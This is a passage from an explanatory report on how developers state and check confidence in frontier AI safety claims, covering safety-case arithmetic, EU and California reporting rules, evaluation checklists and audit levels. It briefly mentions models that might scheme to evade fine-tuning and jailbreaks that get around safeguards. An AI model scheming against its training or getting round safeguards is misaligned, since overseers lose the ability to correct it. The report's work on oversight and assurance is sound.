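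First, the argument must be logically sound. The developer divides the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, the smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one, and the developer must write down any condition this depends on, called a side-claim. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the larger claim is that the developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within 7 days. The three supporting claims are that detection takes at most 1 day, revising the safety case at most 5 days, and shutting the model down at most 1 day. These add up to 7 days only if each task starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the developer writes that condition down as a side-claim, where a reviewer can easily spot and challenge it.

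Bloomfield and Rushby require the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that the developer has examined every credible objection and is confident that none remains that would change the decision. A step in which the evidence only "strongly suggests" the conclusion does not meet this standard, because in their view it must either contain a fallacy or be missing a claim.

To use a test result as evidence, a developer first states what it measured and then argues for what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the sample contained only planes that had survived.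 Most planes hit in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. A developer that builds its test set from attacks its monitors have caught would make the same mistake, because the most dangerous attacks may have gone unnoticed.

They also ask how much a piece of evidence adds. High confidence in a claim may only mean that the developer believed it all along, so they compare confidence before and after the evidence. One measure they use, due to Keynes, is

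$$\log\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}$$

where $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. An assessor who moves from 50% to 90% confidence gets a score of 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as rather lukewarm. Another measure, which Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

$$\log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

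Scoring a test result by how much more likely it is if the safety claim is true than if it is false seems especially useful for AI safeguards. If all 3,000 test requests are crude, even poor safeguards might stop every one. That result would be almost as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, so the score would be close to zero despite the large number of tests.

Varied evidence raises confidence more than repeated evidence of the same kind. After 3,000 clean automated tests, another 3,000 like them would add little, but weeks of failed attempts by a team of skilled human attackers would add much more. Neither Bloomfield and Rushby nor Barrett and colleagues set a score at which evidence becomes sufficient, so each developer, or its regulator, would have to choose one.

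### How doubts accumulate

Assessors estimate an argument's probability only when the argument is sound. They assign a confidence to each piece at the bottom of the argument and combine these step by step up to the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried the two methods of combining confidences that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended at the time. The product method multiplies the confidences and assumes that the supporting claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where a doubt is 1 minus a confidence, and gives a lower limit on the combined confidence that holds even if the claims are related.

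The 7-day shutdown argument has seven components: the three supporting claims, a side-claim for the evidence behind each of them, and the side-claim about delays. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% in the supporting claims, the product method gave the 7-day claim about 20% confidence. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the other method gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then asked what common confidence $q$ all seven components would need to reach 95% overall:

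$$q^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 0.9927 \qquad\qquad 7q - 6 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 0.9929$$

Both methods give the figure of about 99.3% mentioned earlier. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a claim such as "executives will take a profitable model offline within a day". A full safety case has many more components, and if it had 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

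Barrett and colleagues warn that the result depends on the structure of the argument. They assumed that every component has to hold, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the score. A developer that splits its argument into more and smaller steps therefore gets a lower score, even though splitting it this way usually makes the argument more careful. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise the score.

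Bloomfield and Rushby have since changed their method in this direction. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends either older calculation for general use, because the results are always very low near the top of the argument and hardly depend on its content. The new method starts with how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table applies the old and new rules to the same two supporting claims, one held with 95% confidence and the other with 90%.

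| How the two claims support the main one | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| Both must hold, and they may be related | Add the doubts | At least 85% |
| Each covers a separate half of the risk | Average the confidences | 92.5% |
| One removes only doubts that the other also removes | Take the higher confidence | 95% |
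| Each removes doubts about the whole claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |

The highest figure depends on the lines of evidence being independent, which the developer also has to argue for. If assessors are only 90% confident that two lines are different enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is less than the stronger line had alone. Independence matters even more when confidence in each line is low. Two claims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

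The new method does not help with the shutdown example, because detection, revision and shutdown all have to succeed in turn, and extra confidence in one cannot make up for a failure of another. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat this example as a type of step for which the older methods are still appropriate. The 99.3% is therefore a reasonable requirement for that part of the argument, but a poor guide to a safety case in which independent kinds of evidence support the same claim.

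### Looking for defeaters

A developer arguing that its own model is safe has a motive to find the argument convincing. Assurance 2.0 therefore includes a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can rebut the claim, as when someone publishes a working jailbreak. It can undermine the evidence, for instance by showing that the scoring software missed harmful answers. Or it can undercut the inference from the evidence to the claim, for instance by showing that the test requests were nothing like real ones.

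Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which prosecution and defence are biased in opposite directions. They want the team that wrote the safety case to attack it first, then colleagues who had no part in writing it, then outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

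Under the rules, while a defeater is open, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top. Any probability attached to those claims is meaningless until someone refutes the defeater or the developer accepts it as a minor remaining doubt. In the shutdown example, one defeater is evidence that the company would not follow its emergency protocol under pressure. Even a perfect rehearsal of the protocol would not settle whether the company would follow it in a real emergency.

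Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater, or doubt about a claim, should raise confidence or only restore the confidence lost to the doubt. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple alternative to a percentage, the Baconian probability, which reports the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. A score of 7|10 means the developer has resolved seven of ten known doubts. Readers can see that three are open, but the score treats all doubts as equal, so a developer could improve it by listing trivial ones and refuting them.

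### Remaining doubts

No real safety case eliminates every doubt, so the last part of Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to list those that remain, assess the risk each poses and decide whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by source: steps that do not quite guarantee their conclusions, minor weaknesses that affect many pieces of evidence, and reasoning that is valid in general but may not fit the particular use. Barrett and colleagues propose adding doubts about the outside world, such as what attackers will be able to do next year.

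Barrett and colleagues ran into a problem when they applied this method to AI. Nobody can test a model for types of cyberattack that do not exist yet, so the safety case relies on monitoring to catch them after release. The method requires the developer to assess the risk from the remaining doubt about whether the monitoring would work in time, but the size of that risk depends on attacks that nobody can describe. The researchers suggest that developers may have to argue instead that society or the system could withstand and recover from such an attack, which is a different kind of claim and would need its own evidence.

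### A panel made of language models

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities for claims about the future. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed least between rounds.

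They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's, meaning that they more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse template were to hold up. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have a financial incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to evade fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 points.

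Barrett and colleagues value the procedure mainly because others can repeat it, unlike a meeting of human experts. But repeatable results can still be inaccurate. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and so may share the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who trained separately. Success on questions about world events is also weak evidence of skill at judging safety arguments, where there are few known outcomes to check against. The most useful result may be that even a sympathetic estimate gave most of the template's defeaters a more than even chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to resolve most of them, and they suggest combining models with human forecasters.

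### Whether confidence should be a number

Besides the practitioners' distrust that Barrett and colleagues reported, the case against numbers includes tests of the methods that produce them. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, and got implausible results from every one by altering the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods used probability both to check whether an argument was sound and to measure confidence in it, and that probability is bad at checking soundness. They say their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is good evidence that it avoids some known errors, but not that its percentages match how often such arguments turn out to be right.

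Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will carry over to frontier AI, which is non-deterministic and highly uncertain. They point out that both safety engineers and AI researchers accept qualitative arguments. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model did nothing bad in tests. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the safety argument. If they are right, a percentage calculated from tests before release leaves out much of the basis for confidence in a model's safety.

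They also describe a limit of calculating risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, as engineers often do. If the harm is the end of humanity and its severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk, so the calculation cannot distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test avoids this problem because a developer may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

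Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a broader alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced safety case weighs safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including effort in proportion to risk. Giving a single probability for the whole case would hide most of the trade-offs the case is supposed to expose.

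Defenders of numbers reply that words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the disaster. But they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where numbers misled. Engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

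The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and they still put logic and the search for defeaters ahead of any percentage. Feakins and colleagues think that numerical standards comparable to safety integrity levels could help AI developers, despite long-standing reservations about them.

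Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating any probability that matters to the decision in the claim itself and arguing for it there. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than "three nines", or 99.9%. The invented Grade 2 claim has the same form. With such a claim, the developer could list the defeaters it had refuted and the doubts it had decided to accept.

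## What has to be written down, and how developers state their confidence today

Nobody can check a developer's stated confidence without the records behind it. To judge a claim of 95% confidence in a failure rate, a reader needs to know how many requests the developer tried, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were running, and how it recognised failures. The European Union and California both require developers of the most capable models to document risks at release. Neither requires developers to grade their confidence, though the EU's rules come closer to doing so.

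### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

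A developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. Among other things, the report must contain:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and the instructions that govern its behavior;
- a detailed justification for why its risks are acceptable;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
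- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the risk estimates and all relevant test results, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators.

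The five samples show an official what the tests are like but would rarely reveal a failure. If safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 requests, five random results have about a 0.5% chance of including one. The AI Office can request a larger sample.

The justification has to include a safety margin, which is the Code's main provision for doubt. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people get around the safeguards. Developers choose the size of the margin and have to explain it. In the invented example, suppose the developer considers 1 failure in 1,000 prohibited requests acceptable, and halves that rate to allow for attacks its testers did not think of. It would need 5,990 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, rather than 2,995. The extra tests would not show that halving the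 rate was enough, because the margin covers errors that the sample cannot measure. The developer has to argue for the size of the margin separately.

The Code does not require developers to give a confidence level for their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. They must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix or a probability distribution. The most explicit requirement to state uncertainty applies to the developer's safety framework, a separate document that describes how the company assesses and manages risk in general. The framework must forecast when the developer will have a model in the next risk tier and state the uncertainties behind the forecast.

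The Code's standard for tests resembles the invented Grade 3. Tests must have internal validity (the results are accurate in the test setting) and external validity (the results are a good guide to behavior outside it). They must also be reproducible. A developer can show reproducibility by having an independent party repeat the tests, as Grade 3 requires, by giving the AI Office its data and code, or by using publicly available tools.

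The list of conditions that would end the justification is the closest the Code comes to the defeaters of a safety case. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update its report. It must also update the report after a material change in the model's abilities, tools or uses, after a serious incident or near miss with that model or a similar one, or when new developments cast doubt on the tests. If the developer is changing the model itself, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

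A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim one. The interim report must include the justification, the margin and the conditions, but it need not include the test results. For about three weeks after a release, the AI Office could have the developer's conclusion without the data it needs to check it.

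The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request. A regulator investigating a failure years later should therefore be able to find out what the developer tested.

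### California's transparency report

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

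A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

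SB 53 does not require developers to state uncertainty, a safety margin or a level of confidence. It also does not require them to report how many tests they ran, under what conditions, or which events would change their conclusion. A developer could arguably comply by describing its assessment in general terms and reporting that the risk was low. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is hard to prove false.

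Under SB 53, developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule is much narrower than the EU's. SB 53 alone may not require a developer to keep test logs that it summarised but never included in the document, because they would not obviously count as redacted information. An investigator would need those logs to recalculate a failure rate.

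One company may have to satisfy both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and less on SB 53 and existing company policies. A developer that kept records to the EU's standard would have most of what California's summaries require.

### What a reader needs to interpret a test

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more exact standard for reporting tests that use sets of questions to measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist has 28 items in six groups.

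| Part of the evaluation | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat in question; the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; who wrote the answer key and checked it; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
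| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards switched on and any attempts to bypass them; the techniques for drawing out the model's full ability |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores; statistical uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores, who took the test, how they took it and how it differed from the model's; or the reason for having no human scores, and another comparison |
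| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this beforehand; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

A reader gives each item one point, half a point or none. A high total means the developer described its evaluation well, but the evaluation may still be poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the total to judge whether a model is safe. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

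Several items directly concern confidence. The developer can report statistical uncertainty as a confidence interval or a standard error, a common measure of how much a result might vary by chance. A standard error would be misleading if safeguard tests found no failures, because the usual formula would give zero. The developer would appear certain that its safeguards never fail, when the tests support only an upper bound on the failure rate.

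The developer also has to state which scores would rule out a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of people with an undergraduate science education, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that it has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A test may therefore fail to rule out a capability and still not show that the model has it.

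Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them scored the reporting independently, and the group then settled any differences. The reporting on one of OpenAI's tests fully or partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or specified what would prove its conclusions wrong. All three predate the checklist and the EU's duties, so later reports may be more complete.

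They also found that a detail of test format could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no gain in ability. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only later. But a reader of the original report had no reason to suspect that the easier version could hide an improvement.

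Missing comparisons can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers learn much more about the danger from the same results when they are compared with experts' scores.

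Elicitation is hard to report because developers can try so many techniques. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU Code's requirement to match the abilities of likely attackers. Its entries include flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and weapons tests in which a model got five attempts. Readers need such details because a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed by its fifth.

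### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The US standards agency, NIST, is developing broader guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated tests of language models. The draft is meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Another NIST draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

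NIST's AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), deals more directly with confidence. Repeated runs on the same questions show how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not how it would do on different questions. Keller and colleagues use a family of statistical models that can separate these sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is. In a simple model of this kind, the probability that AI model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

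$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_j)}}$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, the uncertainty in the model's estimated ability will reflect the choice of questions. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 models on three benchmarks, and reports that it often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

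A developer could use the same approach to find out whether its safeguards are weak against particular types of request. But if the safeguards stopped all 3,000 requests, the developer would learn little about which ones are hard to stop.

Most of this guidance does not fit a claim about safeguards. The first version of STREAM covers question sets but not red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its items to be useful for red-teaming too. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. A developer claiming that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests would have to adapt guidance written for other kinds of tests.

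### How developers word their conclusions

OpenAI's public wording about cybersecurity became more definite in 2026. It had assigned models to its High tier as a precaution, applying the tier's safeguards without first showing that the models belonged there. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical tier. In September it placed the model in that tier.

A developer can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" a capability whenever it has no test that convincingly excludes it, whether staff put the chance that the model is Critical at 2% or at 60%. Placing a model at Critical is a positive finding, so readers can expect evidence that the model can do what the tier describes. But readers cannot learn from the tier's definition how sure OpenAI is that the model belongs there.

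A developer can be right to give its model a cautious rating before it is sure the model warrants it, just as a medical panel can be right to make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. The developer could honestly report low confidence that its model is Critical and high confidence that its safeguards would be adequate if it were. The second claim matters more to anyone deciding whether the model is safe to release.

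Anthropic uses a verbal scale for misalignment risk, which it rated "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Its explanation for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 showed that such ratings can rest on judgment about recent incidents as well as on tests. A reader can tell that "low" is worse than "very low", but neither word conveys a probability on its own. The IPCC defines "likely" for its readers, and Anthropic could define its ratings in a similar way.

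Anthropic's findings on its thresholds are clearer about the danger than about how confident Anthropic is. Each finding is either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not. A model that almost reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, would get the same result as one that fell far short, and a reader could tell the difference only from the accompanying discussion. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a natural place to state a level of confidence and list unresolved doubts.

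Developers could also write their arguments down earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues, which would let someone examine the argument while it was still possible to stop training. The EU Code requires lighter tests throughout development but a full assessment only before release, and California's transparency report is also due at release.

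A safety case for a model in training would need different evidence. The developer could not measure the failure rate of unfinished safeguards on a model that was still changing. It could make claims about what the model can access from inside the training system, how quickly staff would notice a problem, and which results would make them stop training. Each claim would need an expiry point, such as a given amount of further training, because the model would keep changing.

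### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A developer's conclusion that a model is below a threshold, or safe enough to release, depends on the rules in its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with a quotation, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

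The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors. But it would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. A confidence grade would fall under risk analysis, where no developer offers a very good model to copy.

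Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. This makes a confidence figure much less useful, because nobody can say how confident a developer should be that a risk is acceptable until the developer defines "acceptable".

Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The researchers conclude that this discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. If a company commits to pausing when a test score passes a set level, a regulator can check the score and whether the company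 paused, whereas almost any conduct would satisfy a commitment only to consider pausing.

Developers have a reason to want this freedom, because they cannot predict every situation and a rigid rule might prove harmful. But vague wording also helps them legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. The EU Code has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on the word "appropriate". It defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so developers and regulators could still disagree about nearly every case.

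Stelling and colleagues favour pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a set level of danger, its safeguards must reach a set level of effectiveness. The invented claim could supply the second condition. Once a model entered the Critical tier, its safeguards would have to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring involved judgment. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The EU Code now requires a changelog of revisions, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

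### Records for the invented claim

Current rules and standards already cover most of what a graded claim would need, but in different documents. The EU Code covers the conditions under which a justification would no longer hold, and STREAM covers the model version, the test details and the elicitation effort. They lack an exact statement of confidence and a named person who vouches for it.

The test record has to include runs the developer abandoned or repeated, and state when the developer decided how many tests to run. The signatory should have the power to stop the release, because someone without that power has little reason to question the evidence.

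The events that void the claim need careful wording. A single failure should not void it, since the claim allows for some. But a newly published technique that works reliably could push the failure rate past the claimed limit. If 1% of prohibited requests used it and half of those succeeded, it alone would cause 5 failures per 1,000 prohibited requests, five times the limit. The developer therefore has to watch for techniques that could spread and estimate how common they have become.

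The table sets out one possible set of records for the three invented grades. The test numbers assume no failures.

| Record (invented example) | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "We tested the safeguards", with 1 in 1,000 as a target at most | The safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests under the stated conditions, with 95% confidence | The same limit, with 99% confidence |
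| Model version | Name and release date | Exact versions of the model, safeguards and system instructions, and any differences from the released product | As Grade 2, with a way for an outsider to confirm the match |
| Test conditions | Short description | Source of the requests, sampling method, languages, tools, retries, and definitions of a prohibited request and a failure | As Grade 2, with evidence that the conditions match real use |
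| Tests and failures | Totals for both | Totals for all runs, including abandoned ones, and the plan fixed beforehand; at least 2,995 tests | As Grade 2, with at least 4,603 tests, plus the outsider's own totals |
| Elicitation effort | Who tested and for how long | Attack methods, testers' skills, hours and computing budget | As Grade 2, with a comparison to the resources of likely attackers |
| Known defeaters | Successful attacks the developer knows of | Every known doubt, with its refutation or the reason for accepting it | As Grade 2, plus the outsider's objections and the replies |
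| Responsible signatory | Head of the testing team | Executive with the power to stop the release | The same executive, with the outsider signing for its own results |
| Events that void the claim | Release of a different version | Material change to the model, safeguards or tools; discovery of a scoring error; a reliable new attack that could push failures above the limit | As Grade 2, plus evidence that real requests differ from the test set, or the passing of a fixed expiry date |

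## Independent checking and the four AI Assurance Levels

Good records allow an outsider to check a safety claim, but the value of the check depends on how much the developer lets the outsider see. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how deep an audit goes. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside teams work inside the companies, and Illinois had passed a requirement for annual audits starting in 2028.

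### Why a developer's own grade is weak evidence

A developer that grades its own claim benefits from a high grade whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers have sound evidence for Grade 2. All of those developers claim Grade 2, but so do 60% of the others. A reader who sees a Grade 2 claim should then be 62.5% confident that the evidence is sound, up from 50% before seeing it.

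If an auditor approves 95% of sound claims and rejects 80% of unsound ones, a claim that passes the audit deserves about 89% confidence. If the auditor mostly takes the developer's word and rejects only 20% of unsound claims, a pass raises the reader's confidence to just 66%. Independence adds little unless the auditor has the time, skill and access to catch a bad claim.

Few outside evaluators had that kind of access in 2025. Brundage and colleagues report that most had only the access the public had, and that system cards sometimes did not name the evaluators. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what these evaluators tested and published.

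Even an accurate finding can mislead if it covers only part of what a company does. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved public model while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, for example when software lets a model carry out a long series of actions.
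- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the model itself and run it without the safeguards.

### What an auditor does at each level

Auditors look mainly for mistakes and careless work at the two lower levels, and also try to rule out deliberate deception at the two higher ones. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Readiness forecast, January 2026 |
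|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through its programming interface (API), with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, tries some attacks, interviews key staff | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, attacks the safeguards extensively, checks that the audited model is the released one, interviews staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
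| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, training data, records of computing use, internal messages about safety | Monitors models and computing use continuously, reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; facilities, at short notice | Uses several independent teams, inspects hardware, makes unannounced visits, tries to defeat its own verification tools | Possibly late 2027 |

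At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious mismatches between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss an ability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or a policy that staff ignore in practice. As with limited assurance in ordinary auditing, the auditor reports only that they found no evidence of a problem. A typical conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

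An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine. For instance, they could report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

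At AAL-3 the auditor may examine anything, and should catch most concealment. The auditor might conclude, for example, that it can see all major training runs and that computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. Someone could still deceive the auditor by compromising the monitoring tools or the hardware supply chain. Brundage and colleagues accept that a party who expects the company to exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

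AAL-4 is designed for that sceptic and based on the verification of arms control treaties. It might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Auditors at this level should be able to detect even fairly small secret training runs. They might conclude from hardware checks and cryptographic logs that a company has complied with limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. A completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat these checks.

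Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse or drop a level automatically if any of these conditions changes.

### Two audits of the same 3,000 tests

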